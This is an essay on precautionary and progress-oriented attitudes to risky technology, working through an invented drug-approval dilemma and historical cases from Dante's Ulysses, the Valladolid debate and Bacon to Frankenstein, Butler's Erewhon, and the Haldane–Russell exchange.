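# Precaution and progress in the debate over powerful technology, from the voyages of discovery to artificial intelligence

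## The two attitudes and what they disagree about

People usually have to decide whether to allow a powerful new technology before they know how much good or harm it will do. They tend to take one of two broad attitudes. Those with a precautionary attitude think serious possible harm justifies restraint even before the harm is proven. Those with a progress-oriented attitude think a new technology should go ahead unless someone shows that it does harm, because people also die or live worse when it is delayed. The two camps have argued for centuries, over ocean voyages, atomic bombs, pesticides and altered genes, and in 2026 they are arguing over artificial intelligence. The formal version of the first attitude is the precautionary principle, a family of legal and ethical rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm. The futurist Max More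 responded with a formal version of the second, the proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate.

Real cases are a poor place to start, because the facts are usually in dispute along with everything else. An invented one is simpler.

### A cure that may do damage

A company has developed a drug for a disease that kills 10,000 people a year, and the drug cures everyone who takes it. Early laboratory results suggest, but do not prove, that traces of the drug pass from patients into drinking water and do lasting damage to people who drink it. If they do, two years of sales will eventually kill 200,000 people. A two-year study would settle the question. The government can keep the drug off the market until the study ends, or permit it now and withdraw it if the study finds damage.

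| | The drug is harmless | The drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict for two years** | False alarm: 20,000 patients die whom a safe drug would have cured | Correct restriction: 20,000 patients die, and 200,000 other people escape the damage |
| **Permit at once** | Correct permission: nobody dies | Missed hazard: the patients live, and 200,000 other people die |

A false alarm means restricting a technology that would have been safe, and a missed hazard means permitting one that turns out to be harmful. When the government decides, it does not know whether the technology is safe. If it restricts more drugs on suspicion, it will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms, and if it restricts fewer, the reverse happens. Only better evidence reduces both errors together, but gathering it takes time, and in this case each year of delay leads to 10,000 deaths.

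Given a probability *p* that the drug is harmful, the government can compare the expected deaths from each choice. Waiting leads to 20,000 deaths whether or not the drug is harmful, and permission leads to an expected 200,000 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 10 percent. At 2 percent, permission leads to 4,000 expected deaths and is the better choice; at 30 percent, it leads to 60,000, and the government should wait. People with cautious and bold temperaments could both accept this calculation.

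They reach different conclusions when nobody can give a value for *p*, or when they do not agree that a death in one cell of the table counts as much as a death in another. Most of their disagreement is about four questions: who has to provide the evidence, which of the two errors is worse, whether society can learn by trying the technology and correcting its mistakes, and who has the right to decide for the people exposed.

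### Who has to provide the evidence

The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence. Either the developer must show that a technology is safe, or objectors must show that it is harmful. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) write in *Knowing and acting* that the precautionary side considers a technology guilty until proven innocent, while the other side considers it innocent until proven guilty. The burden of proof determines what happens while the answer is still unknown. For example, a new drug stays off the market until the study is finished if the company has the burden, but pharmacies sell it in the meantime if the objectors do.

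People often confuse the burden of proof, which is about who must provide evidence, with the standard of proof, which is about how much evidence is enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proposal to place the burden on developers requires them to show safety only up to some threshold. The article argues that critics of precaution misread this proposal when they complain that it would end all progress because no developer could ever prove a product absolutely safe. A developer who faces a low threshold may have an easier time than an objector who faces a high one. Other proposals share the burden by requiring objectors to offer some evidence of serious harm and developers to hand over information about the product.

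The burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out. A company that must show its drug is safe has a reason to study it, but if the company may sell the drug until someone else shows harm, it has a reason not to, since the study can only bring bad news. This seems to be one of the better arguments for precaution, because it holds even for people who are optimistic about the drug.

Objectors who carry the burden of proof also face a statistical difficulty. If a drug injures one user in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 37 percent chance of including no injured patient, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, find that people regularly mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. They point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before it classes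 a chemical as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and that it had put only one substance in that class.

### Which error is worse

Scientists mostly guard against false positives, or claims of a connection that does not exist, because a false belief distorts the work built on it. In return, they accept that they will miss some real connections for a while, which are false negatives. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy think regulators should guard more against false negatives. A regulator's job is to prevent harm, and wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous. Most people make the same choice with antivirus software, since they would rather it flag a harmless program than let a malicious one through.

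The comparison makes caution look slightly better than it should, since a wrongly flagged program wastes only a few minutes, while people die when a drug is wrongly delayed. Holbrook and Briggle cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point about this "drug lag", that strict review protects people from badly tested drugs but also keeps new drugs from people who need them, so it is unclear which policy is the precautionary one.

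One answer is that a government has a stronger moral duty to avoid harming its population than to help it, so a death from a drug that the government permitted counts for more than a death from a disease that it failed to cure. Whether this is persuasive depends on how one describes the patients who die during the two years. One can say that the disease killed them and the government only failed to help, but if they would have bought the drug, the government did more than that, because it stopped them from getting it.

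A missed hazard tends to come to light eventually because there are victims, but a false alarm may stay hidden, particularly if the restriction also ends the research. Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They therefore exclude scares that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and cases in which the science remains unsettled. The definition is sensible for judging regulators, but it leaves out any safe technology that a government restricted and nobody studied again.

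### Learning by trial and error

People who favour going ahead usually argue that we find out what is dangerous by using things. In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, but he thinks resilience (learning from error how to recover in better shape) usually protects people more. He thinks most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error, and that a government that mandates today's safest practice prevents anyone from finding a safer one. According to the summary of his work at Contemporary Thinkers, he also warns that if a regulator bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about.

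This works best when errors are small and people can correct them. Suppose the only change to the invented case is that the damage heals once the drug is out of the water, so a missed hazard kills 40,000 people instead of 200,000. The break-even probability rises from 10 percent to 50 percent, and the government should permit the drug on much weaker assurances.

Irreversible harm cannot be repaired, whatever people learn from it. If a decision-maker is uncertain now, expects to know more later, and has one option that permanently rules out the others, the options that keep the choice open have extra value, which economists call option value. The standard example is a rainforest. An owner who leaves it intact this year can still log it next year, but a felled forest cannot be restored in that time. The argument holds even if the decision-maker is not particularly averse to risk.

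Irreversibility does not always favour restraint. Waiting can be irreversible too. Greenhouse gases emitted while people debate stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, and patients who die waiting for a two-year study to finish cannot be brought back. It matters more whether anyone is left to learn from a disaster. The deaths from an ordinary drug disaster are irreversible, but doctors stop prescribing the drug, so later patients are safer. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He concludes that for such risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors".

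The logic is hard to fault, so the dispute is over which technologies it applies to. A contributor to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) doubts that it applies to any, arguing that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate everyone and are strong enough to recover from whatever mistakes they make in the normal course of science. This factual claim could be true of every technology so far and still be false of the next one.

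### Deciding for other people

In December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) uses the case to ask what is wrong with exposing people to a risk that never materialises. The boy was unhurt, so an account that counts only injuries gives no grounds for objection.

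Their answer comes from republican political philosophy, in which a person is unfree whenever someone else holds unchecked power over her choices, even if that person never uses it. The traditional example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes but could change his mind tomorrow. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can put people in a similar position. They look for a difference in power, dependence that people cannot escape without great loss, and arbitrariness, meaning that those exposed have no control over how the other party uses its power. They do not think every imposed risk meets these conditions. A swimming coach exposes a pupil to some danger, but the pupil can find another coach.

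This is why it matters, in the invented case, that the damage travels through the water. If the drug endangered only the patients who took it, the government could inform them and let them choose, and many dying people would reasonably take the chance. The people downstream get neither the cure nor a choice. A 5 percent risk that a patient accepts is morally different from a 5 percent risk that a company imposes on a stranger, but the arithmetic above measures only the size of the risk.

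The same reasoning can count against restriction. A patient whom the government refuses the drug is also subject to someone else's decision, and whether she has a say in it depends on the government. At the extreme, restriction would mean a permanent surveillance state that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that such a state would probably do more harm than good, because it would not need to stop pandemics to stay in control and might even cause them.

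### Exploration and domination

Both sides rely on images as well as arguments. The progress-oriented side often pictures technology as exploration. An explorer sails without knowing what is over the horizon, some ships sink, and the survivors bring back something that makes everyone better off. In this picture, discovery requires risk, and those who bear it are usually volunteers. According to Holbrook and Briggle, More and his allies even treat rational risk-taking as the essence of being human. Another essay for the IEET similarly criticizes Bostrom for seeing risk as a threat rather than an opportunity.

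The image of the ship suits people who choose to take a risk, such as a test pilot or a patient in a drug trial. It suits the residents of Chandler less well, and it leaves out the people who already live on the coast where the ship lands.

Cautious writers more often think in terms of domination. They ask who gains power over whom through a technology, and whether its makers will stay in control of it. A technology can raise one of these worries without the other. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Nielsen (2024) discusses artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen thinks the amount of power such a system confers matters more than whether it would escape its makers, which is the focus of much of the discussion, since a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in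 the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

The worry about control goes with the charge of hubris that critics of technology often make. Technological hubris is having more confidence in one's control of a technology than the evidence supports. The charge concerns the evidence available when someone made the decision, so a bad outcome does not establish it. If the drug company tests the water carefully, reports a 2 percent chance of damage, and the damage occurs, it may have made no mistake, since unlikely events sometimes happen. If it instead runs no test and announces that its engineers can filter out any residue, it is guilty of hubris even if the drug proves harmless. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a related failing among risk analysts, who give themselves an "illusion of control" by applying methods that need reliable probabilities to problems where no one has them.

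### Positions between the two

Few people hold either attitude in its pure form. Holbrook and Briggle compare the choice to gardening. The cautious gardener inspects the seeds before sowing, and the bold one sows first and weeds later. But even the bold gardener knows something before sowing, and the cautious one eventually sows. Holbrook and Briggle conclude that the two attitudes differ only in how much to find out before acting.

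Many people also hold one attitude about some technologies and the other about the rest. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, is cautious about fracking for oil and gas and enthusiastic about solar and wind power. A libertarian who generally dislikes regulation may favour precaution when a company wants to drill next to his house. Holbrook and Briggle take seriously the cynical reading that people decide what they want on other grounds and pick the matching principle afterwards.

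There are better reasons, however, to be more cautious about some technologies than others. The European Environment Agency argues that the case for precaution depends on the ratio of knowledge to ignorance, which is low for emerging technologies. On that basis, one could be relaxed about a new painkiller from a familiar class of drugs and wary of a new kind of organism. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion by weighing probabilities. He argues that this works better than placing a heavy burden of proof on either side, which leads to extreme conclusions, but finds that it still supports a high degree of caution about novel and transformative technologies.

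Sometimes one person holds both attitudes toward the same technology. Nielsen worked largely on artificial intelligence from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should have. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his own book on neural networks offline. He left the book up because he decided such gestures were short-sighted, but he kept worrying about whether he should be doing science at all.

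## Voyages, conquest and Bacon's programme, from Dante to 1872

Mixed feelings about science like Nielsen's have a long history. Dante's *Divine Comedy*, written in the early fourteenth century, includes a story about the Greek hero Ulysses, who tells it from inside a flame in Hell. Ulysses sets out on a last voyage because he wants to see the world. He comes to the Pillars of Hercules, the headlands on either side of the Strait of Gibraltar, which Dante says Hercules put there to stop anyone going further. In a short speech, Ulysses persuades his tired old crew to sail on, telling them that they were not made to live like brutes but to pursue virtue and knowledge. After five months at sea they sight a mountain, and a whirlwind comes off the land and sinks the ship with everyone aboard.

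Readers have never agreed about what Dante's Ulysses did wrong. Digital Dante's *The Epic Hero*, a commentary on the episode, sets out the main positions. Fubini thought Dante simply admired the voyage and damned Ulysses for something else. Nardi thought the voyage itself was the sin, and the same sin as Adam's, because Ulysses wanted knowledge beyond a limit God had set. Others point out that Dante puts Ulysses among people who gave fraudulent advice, and his speech to the crew was certainly bad advice. The commentary rejects both simple admiration and simple condemnation, and suggests Dante damned Ulysses partly to subdue the same hunger for knowledge in himself.

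If Ulysses sinned by crossing the line, nobody should cross it, but if his sin was talking his crew into it, another captain could make the same voyage innocently, provided he told his sailors what they were risking.

Ulysses also promises his crew a world without people, so he has no reason to think his arrival will harm anyone. Later explorers reached inhabited lands, but Lombardi (2023), in *… And Maybe Sometime*, describes how chroniclers from Columbus's time onward cast one captain after another as a new Ulysses, and so told conquest as a story of discovery. She points out that Dante's hero conquers nobody and never mentions glory. By contrast, a picture in Abraham Ortelius's atlas shows Magellan's ship firing cannons into the sea, beside verses in which glory is the ship's reward.

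Three centuries after Dante, the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon put the same pillars on the title page of *The Great Instauration* (1620), his plan for rebuilding the sciences. A ship sails between them, above the prophecy from the Book of Daniel that many will pass through and knowledge will increase. In Dante's story a god's son set the limit, but Bacon argues in his preface that people hold themselves back by overrating the knowledge they have and underrating their power to get more. He says these mistakes stand like "pillars of fate" in their way. He also thinks people need better equipment, and he compares his new method of inquiry to the compass. Sailors who steered by the stars could follow a coast or cross a small sea, but they needed the compass to cross an ocean.

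### Spain stops to ask whether conquest is just

Bacon's picture had a political model in the emblem of the Spanish empire, which used the pillars to celebrate its expansion across the Atlantic. Omodeo notes the close resemblance in *Bacon's Anthropocene*. The emblem came from Charles V, Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, whose motto was *Plus ultra*, "further beyond". Yet in April 1550 Charles ordered his subjects in the Americas to stop making new conquests until a panel of theologians and lawyers had advised him on whether and how they could conquer justly.

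This was a moratorium, an ordered and usually temporary halt, and an early case of a government stopping its own expansion on moral grounds. (Ming China had given up its ocean voyages in the previous century, but largely because of cost and court politics.) The panel met in Valladolid, Spain, in 1550 and 1551, and heard two men separately. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle, had never visited the Americas. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop, had spent decades there, and as a young man had lived off the forced labour of native people.

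Sepúlveda gave four reasons why Spain could justly make war on the native peoples before preaching to them. He said they committed grave sins, above all idolatry and human sacrifice. He argued that they were barbarians, whom Aristotle would have called slaves by nature, and would be better off under wiser rulers. Missionaries could spread the faith more easily once soldiers had secured the country. War would also rescue innocent people whom native priests would otherwise sacrifice.

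He backed the last reason with a calculation. He claimed that, according to everyone who came back from Mexico, its people used to sacrifice more than 20,000 victims a year. Thirty years had passed since the conquest, so he reasoned that the Spaniards had saved 600,000 lives, and he doubted that the fighting had killed more people than a single year of sacrifices. A drug company might make the same argument, that delay lets people die, and his version would be a serious one if the numbers were right.

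Las Casas did not believe that the Mexicans had sacrificed even fifty people a year, and he accused the Spaniards of killing far more. His other arguments did not depend on the numbers. He held that a ruler may not rescue innocent people by a war that will kill more of them. He cited the native peoples' cities, laws and governments as evidence that they were not barbarians in Aristotle's sense. He denied that Spain had any authority to punish the idolatry of people who had never been Christians or Spanish subjects, and he thought that missionaries could bring people to the faith only by persuasion.

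Las Casas's estimate of the sacrifices was almost certainly too low, and Sepúlveda's estimate of the deaths from conquest was far too low because he counted only the fighting. Epidemics that followed the Spaniards' arrival had killed millions of people in Mexico by 1550. Nobody at Valladolid knew what caused the epidemics, and nobody could have included them in an estimate beforehand. They are a clear example of a missed hazard, and of why people distrust estimates of harm made by those who want to go ahead.

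The panel never issued a collective ruling, and each man claimed to have won. The order changed fairly little in practice. It freed nobody who already lived under Spanish rule, and in Chile Pedro de Valdivia kept pushing south into Mapuche country during the years of the debate. By 1556 the crown was again authorising expeditions. Sepúlveda never got permission to print his main book on the subject in Spain. In 1573 Philip II, Charles's son, issued new rules requiring colonists to speak of "pacification" instead of "conquest" and to settle peacefully where they could, though the rules still allowed force against people who resisted. I would not call the halt meaningless, since a powerful government conceded that it needed to justify itself. But the men it was supposed to restrain lived an ocean away from the king and made their fortunes by conquest, and he had few ways to stop them.

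### A conquest without victims

Bacon thought that the conquest of nature, unlike the conquest debated at Valladolid, needed no justification because no people would be defeated. He makes the case in aphorism 129 of the first book of his *Novum Organum*, published in 1620 as part of the *Instauration*, where he ranks three kinds of ambition. The first is to gain power for oneself within one's own country, which he calls vulgar. The second is to extend one's country's power over other countries, which he finds more dignified but just as greedy. The third and noblest is to extend the power of the whole human race over the universe. Later writers call this aim the mastery of nature, meaning the use of knowledge to command natural processes for human benefit.

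Bacon ranks inventors above founders of empires because an empire benefits one place for a few ages, while an invention can benefit everyone for as long as people remember it. Discoveries also bring benefits "without causing harm or sorrow to any", he claims, whereas political reform seldom comes without violence. And power over nature requires a certain humility, since "we cannot command nature except by obeying her". To build a dam, for example, an engineer has to take account of how water behaves.

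The claim about harm is hard to reconcile with the rest of the aphorism. A few lines later Bacon names the three inventions that he thinks have most changed the world, and they include gunpowder and the magnetic compass, which had guided the conquerors to the Americas. He also compares civilised Europe with the "most barbarous districts" of the New World and concludes that the difference is great enough to make man a god to man. He attributes this difference to the practical arts, and explicitly not to race, soil or climate. His view is more generous than Sepúlveda's, since anyone could acquire those arts, but Europeans had already used them to conquer the people whom Las Casas defended.

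Bacon anticipated the objection that people would put the arts and sciences to wicked uses. He replied that they could do the same with intelligence, courage, strength, wealth and light. He argued that humanity should recover the right over nature that God gave it, and that reason and religion would then govern how it used the power. First Things' *Empire of science* objects that this optimism about human power is not biblical at all, although Bacon takes the theme of dominion from the Bible. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a new weapon can do more damage than one man's courage or strength, and people have not had long to learn how to restrain its use, as they have with each other's courage and strength.

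Bacon was more guarded in *The Great Instauration*, where he warns readers to seek knowledge for the benefit of life, not for profit, fame or power, and to govern it with charity. He reminds them that the angels fell through lust for power. But he denies that any part of nature is off limits. He argues that Adam fell because he wanted to judge good and evil for himself, not because he studied the animals and named them. So Bacon would have seen nothing wrong with Ulysses passing the pillars, but he would have asked him why he wanted to. Bacon also condemned the rush for quick practical results and compared himself to a farmer who waits for the harvest instead of cutting green corn.

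Bacon's frankest warning comes from his 1609 book of essays on ancient myths. In it, Daedalus, the craftsman who built the Labyrinth for the Minotaur, represents the mechanical arts. Bacon grants that human life owes these arts a great deal, but they also produce poisons, guns and other engines of destruction, which he thinks are crueller than the Minotaur. He adds two observations that complicate any policy. Skill can often undo the harm it has done, as when Daedalus supplied the thread that led people out of the maze. And although the law pursues the makers of forbidden devices, they find hiding places nearly everywhere.

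Bacon wrote this eleven years before he claimed that discoveries harm no one, so he is unlikely to have overlooked the danger. The most charitable reading of aphorism 129 is that he was comparing discovery with war and revolution, and blamed the users of gunpowder for its victims. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't help a king decide whether to allow a new invention as dangerous as gunpowder.

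### Who watches Salomon's House

Bacon came closest to an answer in *New Atlantis*, a short unfinished novel that his chaplain published after his death. European sailors lost in the Pacific reach an unknown island, Bensalem. The island's central institution is Salomon's House, a research institute that aims at "the effecting of all things possible". Twelve of its fellows travel abroad under false nationalities to collect books and experiments, while others experiment at home and find practical uses for the results. They breed new species, have some ability to fly, and build guns more powerful than any European cannon. They also put up statues to Columbus and the inventor of gunpowder.

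The fellows also meet to decide which of their discoveries to publish and which to keep secret, and all of them swear an oath to conceal the secret ones. They reveal some of these to the state and withhold others even from it. This is an early picture of scientists restraining a technology on their own judgment, and it fits poorly with the claim that discoveries hurt nobody.

On a favourable reading of Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the fellows weigh the consequences of each invention and keep secret any that might harm mankind. This is plausible, since they make guns, but Bacon never explains the secrecy, and the fellows might equally be protecting their own position.

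An essay in the journal The New Atlantis reviews the case against Bacon's Bensalem. Robert Faulkner sees the island's peace as the product of a terrifying and opaque political machine, because a single body holds all the religious, scientific and political power and hands out only what it likes. Jerry Weinberger describes the inhabitants as "contented cows". The essay adds that Bensalem became Christian after a great pillar of light appeared over the sea and a fellow of Salomon's House certified it as a miracle. Yet the House has machines for shaping and projecting light, and it alone has the authority to tell true miracles from false ones. The essay concedes that nothing in the story proves a fraud, but nobody on the island could find out if there had been one.

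A second essay in The New Atlantis argues that such readers misjudge Bacon by treating his religion as a disguise. It argues that he sincerely hoped to restore humanity's relation to God first and its dominion over nature second, and that he thought people could not gain the benefits of nature without piety. I find this fairly convincing about Bacon himself, and it explains why he trusted the fellows. But the islanders still depend on the fellows' goodness, much as a slave depends on a master's kindness, and Bacon's sincerity does not help them if a fellow turns out to be bad.

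### Merchant's charge against Bacon

In *The Death of Nature* (1980), the historian Carolyn Merchant argued that Bacon's method was a programme of domination over women as well as nature. In Omodeo's summary of her argument, people had once pictured the earth as a living mother, which made them reluctant to dig into her for metal. That reluctance disappeared when seventeenth-century philosophers began to picture nature as passive matter, and Bacon helped to justify exploiting it. Merchant thinks his language about forcing nature to reveal its secrets echoes the interrogation of accused witches, and she notes that he served James I, who had a strong interest in witchcraft. She also points to the patriarchal families of Bensalem, and thinks Bacon saw the common good from the standpoint of merchants and master craftsmen rather than cottagers.

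Bacon's wording gives her some support. He wants to study nature "under constraint and vexed" because he thinks experiments reveal more about it than observing it undisturbed. He promises to enter neglected regions of knowledge like a general who means to take possession.

Bacon's defenders read the same words differently. The historian Peter Pesic, whom Omodeo cites as a critic of Merchant's accuracy, argues that Bacon did not describe experiment as torture. He reads "vexing" nature as wrestling with it, as mythical heroes wrestled with the sea god Proteus, who kept changing shape until he was held fast. Montuschi, in *Order of man, order of nature*, traces Bacon's idea of dominion to the Book of Genesis. Adam tended a garden before the Fall, but afterwards people needed tools to force a living from hostile ground. Bacon hoped that scientific work could restore some of what they had lost.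 Montuschi adds that an experimenter who intervenes in this way imitates how nature already works.

Omodeo thinks Merchant asks the right questions but finds her history too simple, since even Descartes, the best-known mechanist, modelled his machines partly on living bodies. He also complains that she ignores the socialists who admired Bacon as a liberator.

The defenders seem to have the better argument on torture. Merchant's case requires the metaphors to have changed what people did, and it is not clear that they did. Roman miners washed away whole hillsides in Spain even while Pliny the Elder complained that they were ransacking mother earth. Her argument about politics is stronger. Omodeo recalls that Bacon, in an earlier book addressed to James I, likened himself to Aristotle instructing Alexander the Great and told the king that learning and arms flourish in the same ages. Although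 Bacon distinguished the noble ambition to rule nature from the greedy ambition to rule other countries in aphorism 129, he offered the first as a help to the second when he needed a royal patron.

### Swift and Rousseau

Jonathan Swift satirized this connection between knowledge and rule in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where the rulers' mastery of nature brings their subjects only a new form of domination. The rulers live on Laputa, an island that flies by means of an enormous magnet, and are so absorbed in mathematics and music that servants must tap them with bladders when it is time to speak or listen. If a town below refuses to pay its taxes, the king can hold the island overhead to cut off the town's sun and rain, bombard it with stones, or, as a last resort, drop the island on it. He avoids dropping it mainly because his ministers own estates below and the fall might crack the island.

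On the ground, Gulliver also finds an academy for reforming farming, building and everything else, founded by men who visited Laputa and came home with a smattering of mathematics. One member has spent eight years trying to extract sunbeams from cucumbers. The fields lie waste and the people go hungry because they have abandoned proven methods for ones that might work later. Lord Munodi farms in the old way and prospers, but he has a reputation as an enemy of progress. The academy's supporters once talked him into pulling down a good watermill and building a new one halfway up a mountain, then blamed him when it failed.

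Swift's objection here is limited, since Munodi could have let the projectors build their mill while he kept the old one running, and the country would have lost little. Swift goes further elsewhere, when Gulliver offers to teach the king of the giants how to make gunpowder. The king is horrified and says he would rather lose half his kingdom than know the secret. Gulliver thinks this is narrow-minded, and few of Swift's readers have agreed with him. But the king is sixty feet tall and has no rivals, so he risks little by refusing.

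In 1750 Jean-Jacques Rousseau won a prize from the Academy of Dijon, which had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. His essay, usually called the *First Discourse*, answers that the sciences and arts had made people worse. He argues that learning grows out of idleness and feeds luxury, and that a society that rewards talent instead of virtue gets many clever people but few good citizens. Its citizens also become too soft to defend it. Rousseau cites Egypt, Athens, Rome and China as learned societies that were conquered, and contrasts them with Sparta and the early Romans. He suggests that nature hid its secrets to protect people, as a mother takes a dangerous weapon from her child.

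This is poor history, because Rousseau chose the examples that suited him, and rich countries may attract both scholars and invaders without the scholars being to blame. His more lasting point is that a technology can do exactly what its makers promise and still damage the people who use it, in ways that no test of the product would reveal. Even so, he did not want to abolish science. He praised Bacon, Descartes and Newton as teachers of mankind and thought kings should take such men as advisers, but he opposed spreading learning to everyone else. When critics pressed him, he said that burning the libraries now would only add barbarism to corruption.

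### The explorer who turns back

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) opens with Robert Walton's voyage toward the North Pole, where he hopes to find a new passage and the secret of the magnet. In the revised edition of 1831, he tells Victor Frankenstein, whom his crew has pulled half-frozen off the ice, that one man's life would be a small loss compared with the knowledge he seeks and the dominion over nature it would give humanity. Frankenstein tells Walton his own story as a warning.

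In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature out of dead matter and abandons it in disgust as soon as it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak and read and tries to make friends, but people react with terror and beat it. It then turns to murder. Many people take the moral to be that Victor should never have made the creature, and he says so himself. The creature insists that it was benevolent until misery made it a fiend, which would put the fault in what Victor failed to do after making it. The novel supports both readings, so a maker could learn from it either to stop or to stay and take responsibility for the creation.

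Victor does stop once. The creature demands a female companion and promises to go away with her to South America. Victor agrees, but when he has nearly finished making her, he starts to think about the risks. She might not feel bound by a promise made before she existed, and the two might have children whose descendants could threaten human existence. He asks whether he has the right to inflict this on all later generations for his own benefit, and he tears her to pieces. His reasoning is a modern precautionary argument, in which a small chance of a permanent disaster for everyone outweighs a likely gain now. His decision also does harm, because the creature kills Victor's friend and then his wife in revenge.

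Walton's voyage nearly repeats that of Ulysses but ends differently. Ice surrounds the ship, several of the crew have died, and the sailors demand that Walton turn south if the ice ever lets them out. Victor, who has just spent days warning Walton against ambition, rouses himself and tells the men to "be more than men" and not to go home in disgrace. His speech closely resembles the one Ulysses made at the pillars, but this crew is not persuaded. The ship turns back because the sailors, whose lives are at stake, have a say in the decision. Walton gives in bitterly and complains of their cowardice. He has not learned the lesson of Victor's story, and perhaps Victor hasn't either, since almost his last words are that another man may succeed where he failed.

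### Butler's machines

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that machines were evolving too, and much faster than animals, because people kept the better designs and scrapped the rest. He predicted that over the ages machines would surpass their makers, and humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed and looked after but no longer in charge.

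Butler concluded that humanity should destroy every machine at once, and that if people called this impossible, they proved that their servitude had already begun. But dependence does not prove servitude, since people also depend on wheat without being ruled by it. Dependence does make machines harder to give up, and Butler noticed that it builds up through many small decisions, each sensible at the time.

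He worked the idea out in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a hidden country that has banned machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. Its writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine. Machines show little sign of consciousness, but this does not reassure him, because molluscs show little either, and more conscious animals developed from creatures no more promising. He admits that people could not survive without any machines, so he wants to destroy the ones they can spare and prevent improvements to the rest. This is relinquishment, the permanent abandonment of a technology because it is too dangerous, and he wants it early because he expects that it will soon be impossible.

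An opponent in the same country replies that machines are extra limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens a man's forearm and a railway ticket gives him faster legs, so destroying machines would be a kind of amputation. Butler himself had made this case in an 1865 essay. He denied that he was making fun of Darwin, and it is hard to tell how seriously he took either side.

Butler did see clearly how awkward the policy would be to carry out. The Erewhonians decide to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a figure they reach after long wrangling over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen use for pressing laundry, which they decide to destroy too. The supporters of machinery fight back, and the civil war is said to kill half the population. Centuries later, when a magistrate finds a watch in the narrator's pocket, he has it taken to a museum of broken machines and sends the narrator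 to prison.

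## Scientists question their own work, 1914 to 1960

In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane asked a discussion club in Cambridge whether Butler had been right that people would end up as parasites on their own machines. Before the First World War such doubts had come mostly from poets, clergymen and novelists. Haldane was a scientist, and he had fought in the trenches, where he saw what chemists and engineers had made possible. *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (Haldane, 1924), the printed version of the talk, describes a battle of 1915 in which the masses of smoke seemed to be in charge and the few visible men their servants. Haldane also recalls three Europeans at a dance in India looking up at a new star. The popular theory was that a collision had caused it, but he wondered whether the inhabitants of some distant world had carried out "a too successful experiment in induced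 radio-activity".

He thought people could still stop research if enough of them protested, because science was so recent, but he did not expect them to. Employers protected scientists who made them money, governments wanted an advantage over other governments, and the Labour Party, the most likely alternative, included research in its programme.

### Haldane and Russell

Haldane knew the objection that a man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He answered that science makes old evils so destructive that people finally have to end them. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, he said, but nobody listened until chemists and aircraft designers made war so terrible that governments set up the League of Nations. He thought it might take another world war or two to persuade the majority. He also admitted a fair chance that the next one would make world government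 impossible for a couple of thousand years, a delay he said was negligible to a geologist.

The period is about eighty generations. Haldane was relying on trial and error in which each trial was a whole civilisation, and this works only if the survivors are able to do better.

Haldane also thought that people's morals would change to suit their powers. He argued that drinking another animal's milk must once have seemed disgusting, and he imagined a future student calmly describing how France came to grow 60,000 babies a year outside the womb. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* objects that he has no evidence that anyone was ever revolted by milk. It also argues that if morality follows power, nobody has a standard for calling the result progress. This seems right, and Haldane's own example of war relies on such a standard, because the slaughter of 1914 to 1918 could only teach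 people something if they already thought slaughter was bad.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the war, replied within a year or so. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, feared that rulers would use science to increase their own power rather than to make people happy. Haldane had welcomed faster communication because it brings mankind together, but Russell pointed out that it also strengthens central governments. Before the telegraph, an ambassador or provincial governor had to make most decisions himself, because orders took too long to arrive. The telegraph let the government at home decide for him, and the railway let it send troops if he disobeyed.

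Russell's second point applies to almost any new technology. Reformers imagine that people like themselves will run the reform, but once they have won, they hand it over to the average citizen. Haldane's student had praised selective breeding. Russell expected governments to begin by sterilising people they considered unfit and to end by treating opposition as proof of imbecility. He was not far off, since German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under a law of 1933. His prediction is less impressive, though, because he had himself called the first step desirable.

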